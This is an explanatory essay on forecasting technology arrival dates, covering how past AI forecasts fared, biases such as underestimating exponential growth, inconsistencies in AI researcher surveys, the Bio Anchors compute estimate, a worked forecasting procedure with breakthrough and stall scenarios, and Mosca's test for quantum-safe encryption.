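In October, Todd (2026) graded 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026.

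The largest miss was in mathematics. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027, because he thought finding new ideas might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers.

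Todd bases his verdict mostly on test results and revenue from a period when AI progress sped up, so his examples largely share one cause. Forecasts of other things predicted faster progress than occurred. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027, progress had been only 65 to 75% as fast as forecast, and Naam argues that forecasts based on tests have greatly overestimated the tasks AI can complete at work. Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

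### Underestimating exponential growth

In one of their classic 1975 experiments on exponential growth, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index was growing about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was common for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

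Here, a tenfold error in the level corresponds to less than a twofold error in the waiting time. Someone who answers 2,200 is assuming that the index grows about 1.7-fold a year, and at that pace it reaches 22,000 after 9.3 years instead of five.

Todd describes a related mistake he made with test scores. He had not fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who makes this mistake will treat early gains on a hard test as negligible.

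This bias can't explain every low forecast. Todd also says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, and it would have been good practice for most of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's records. The bias also doesn't explain the climate forecasts, where people expected rapid growth that had not yet begun.

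### One event, two dates

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will surpass people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports on the first survey, which had 352 respondents. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

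Surveyed researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task within about 45 years, but of machines doing every occupation within about 120 years. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that the two questions were meant to be logically equivalent. The gap persisted in the survey of December 2024, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, where the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts doesn't know why they are so far apart.

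Respondents may think about social resistance when they imagine machines replacing every doctor or judge, even though the survey tells them to "think feasibility, not adoption". Or they may find it easier to picture a machine doing a task than a whole job. Either way, the 56-year difference is a reason not to treat either date as researchers' settled opinion.

The answers also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year that matches a given probability, such as 50%, and the other half for the probability by a given year. It then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of the median year, and suggests 2048 to 2103 for full automation.

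Expected dates have also moved earlier with each survey. Respondents gave even odds that AI would be able to do every task by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The latest survey received 1,580 usable responses to almost 20,000 invitations. It probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

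Asking when a technology will arrive, assuming that it does, can hide part of the uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a system that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. After including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, someone with these views would not reach an even chance until about 2057.

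Even professional survey designers can misread their own question. In one round, panellists predicted how other panellists would later describe the state of AI. *Introducing LEAP* at first reported the answers as probabilities of each scenario, and the institute corrected it after readers objected. The two measures differ because someone certain that AI will progress slowly may still expect a quarter of the panel to call the progress rapid.

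### Grading the inputs

A forecast built from a gap and a rate has an advantage over a bare date because people can check its inputs long before the date arrives. Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, basing some of its estimates on the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated how fast developers' effective compute, which also counts gains in efficiency, was growing. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

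Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with later data. She was close on how fast spending would grow and computation would get cheaper. But she assumed better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, while the later data showed efficiency tripling each year.

This error can shift a forecast by about six years. Physical computation for the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.3 gives effective compute growth of 4.7-fold a year, and multiplying it by 3 gives 10.8-fold. A trillionfold gap takes 18 years to close at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one.

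Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. Her main source was a single study of an image-recognition task, in which the computation needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on narrow tests to be faster than progress towards human-level AI. But researchers had already found most of the easy savings on that old task, while there was much more to gain at the frontier. Checking the rate on several tasks, including new and difficult ones, might have shown that her estimate was too low.

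### A procedure for a forecast

A forecaster should first define the requirement precisely enough that people who disagree now would later agree on whether the technology had met it. Lee and Avent's bet on driverless cars is a good model because it specified the cities, the date and the help the passenger could have. If the wording might affect the forecast, a forecaster can ask the question in two ways that should give the same answer. If the answers differ by decades, the forecast's range has to reflect that difference.

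It also helps to measure the gap on more than one scale, including at least one close to the actual use and at least one hard enough to stay useful until the requirement is met. Cotra gives a further reason not to rely on task length alone. People can divide a month of programming into smaller jobs much more easily than an hour of it. If AI systems can do the same, those that handle 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any length, and year-long tasks would not present a separate gap. She doubts this will work completely.

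The next step is to estimate the improvement rate from the technology's own record and from a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability. Suppose a technology has improved by an average of 0.30 a year over five years, with yearly shocks of 0.20. The standard error of that average is 0.20/√5, or 0.09. Suppose also that comparable technologies average 0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between them. The usual way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one over its variance:

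rate = (0.30/0.008 + 0.10/0.010) / (1/0.008 + 1/0.010) = 0.21

A tenfold gap takes 7.7 years to close at the technology's own rate, 23 years at the average rate of the reference class, and 10.9 years at the combined rate. With 20 years of data instead of five, the technology's own record would get much more weight in the combined rate, and the gap would take 8.6 years to close at that rate.

It is hard to decide which cases are comparable. Someone forecasting AI mathematics in 2024 could have used the rate at which mathematicians solve famous problems, which was under one a year, or the time AI took to reach top scores on hard tests, which was often a year or two. These lead to very different dates, and there is no formula for choosing between them. A forecaster can at least give some weight to each of several reference classes. Farmer and Lafond recommend using trends and expert opinion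 side by side, since experts may know things that aren't in the record but can also copy one another or have a stake in the answer.

Before publishing, the forecaster should run the same method on past dates, as in the hindcasts of cost trends, and count how often its ranges contained the outcome. Suppose the 80% ranges did so only half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true spread on that scale is 1.9 times as wide as the forecaster thought, and a range of 5 to 20 years should widen to about 2.7 to 37 years. Hindcasts from neighbouring years share most of their data, so twenty of them may be worth only two or three independent tests.

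### Allowing for breakthroughs and stalls

A trend covers only futures in which progress continues roughly as before. The forecaster can include other futures by giving each a probability and a range of dates. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the steady trend continues, in which case the median time to close the gap is 10 years, with an 80% interval from 5 to 20. There is a 20% chance of a breakthrough, which has an 80% chance of closing the gap within 5 years and is certain to close it within 20. The remaining 20% is for a stall that keeps the gap open for more than 20 years.

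The chance that the gap closes within 5 years is then

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.22

and the chance that it takes more than 20 years is

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.26

| | Steady trend alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 10% | 22% |
| Between 5 and 20 years | 80% | 52% |
| More than 20 years | 10% | 26% |
| Median | 10 years | 10 to 11 years |

The mixture more than doubles the chance of an early arrival but hardly changes the median, because the breakthrough and stall scenarios shift the median in opposite directions. Someone who reports only the median would therefore see no reason to use the mixture.

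The probabilities of a breakthrough and a stall are judgments, but past cases can guide them. About one in five of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's original sample showed no clear improvement, and AI Impacts' collection of jumps suggests up to a 16% chance that a technology meets a given requirement in a sudden leap. Both samples have known biases, so the 20% in the example could easily be 10% or 30% for a particular technology.

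Finally, the forecaster should write down in advance which observations would change these probabilities. For example, if the gap is still open after five years, the chance of a stall rises from 20% to 26%, and the chance that a breakthrough is still coming falls from 20% to 5%. Measurements of the technology can be much more informative than the passage of time. Suppose performance hardly improves for three years, and the forecaster thinks this is twelve times as likely in a stall as under the steady trend. The odds then change from 3 to 1 in favour of the trend to 4 to 1 in favour of a stall.

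An observation is worth listing if its expected result differs between the possible futures. For a driverless car, a forecaster might list the share of failures that nobody has seen before, and for a fusion reactor, they might list whether anyone has started building a large enough machine. Writing these down early makes it harder to explain away a surprise afterwards.

### Acting before the date is known

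Someone preparing for a technology may not need to know when it will arrive. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for organisations whose encryption a quantum computer could break:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. If x plus y is greater than z, the organisation is already too late to protect all its data. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the computer exists, so the old encryption must remain unbroken for x years after the last day it is used.

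Suppose a health service starts replacing its encryption in 2027, takes eight years, and has to keep patient records secret for 15 years after that. Its old encryption has to hold until 2050. The earlier calculations for a plain-grid quantum computer gave dates such as 2040 and 2045 if the number of qubits doubles every 18 months. Both dates fall before 2050, so the health service should start now whichever is right. At Google's slower measured rate, the dates were after 2060 and the records would be safe, but relying on the slowest forecast would be reckless.

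For digital signatures, which prove that a software update or a payment is genuine, x is often close to zero. A forger who gets a quantum computer in 2045 can't use it to install a fake update on a phone in 2035. So the organisation only has to finish replacing the signatures before the computer arrives, although devices that can't be updated may need new signatures many years earlier.

When z is uncertain, the test gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose the mixture in the table described the wait for a quantum computer, and a company needed three years to replace its encryption and needed its messages to stay secret for two years after that. The chance that someone will be able to read messages that should still be secret is 22% if the company starts at once, and between 46 and 50% if it waits five years hoping for a clearer forecast.
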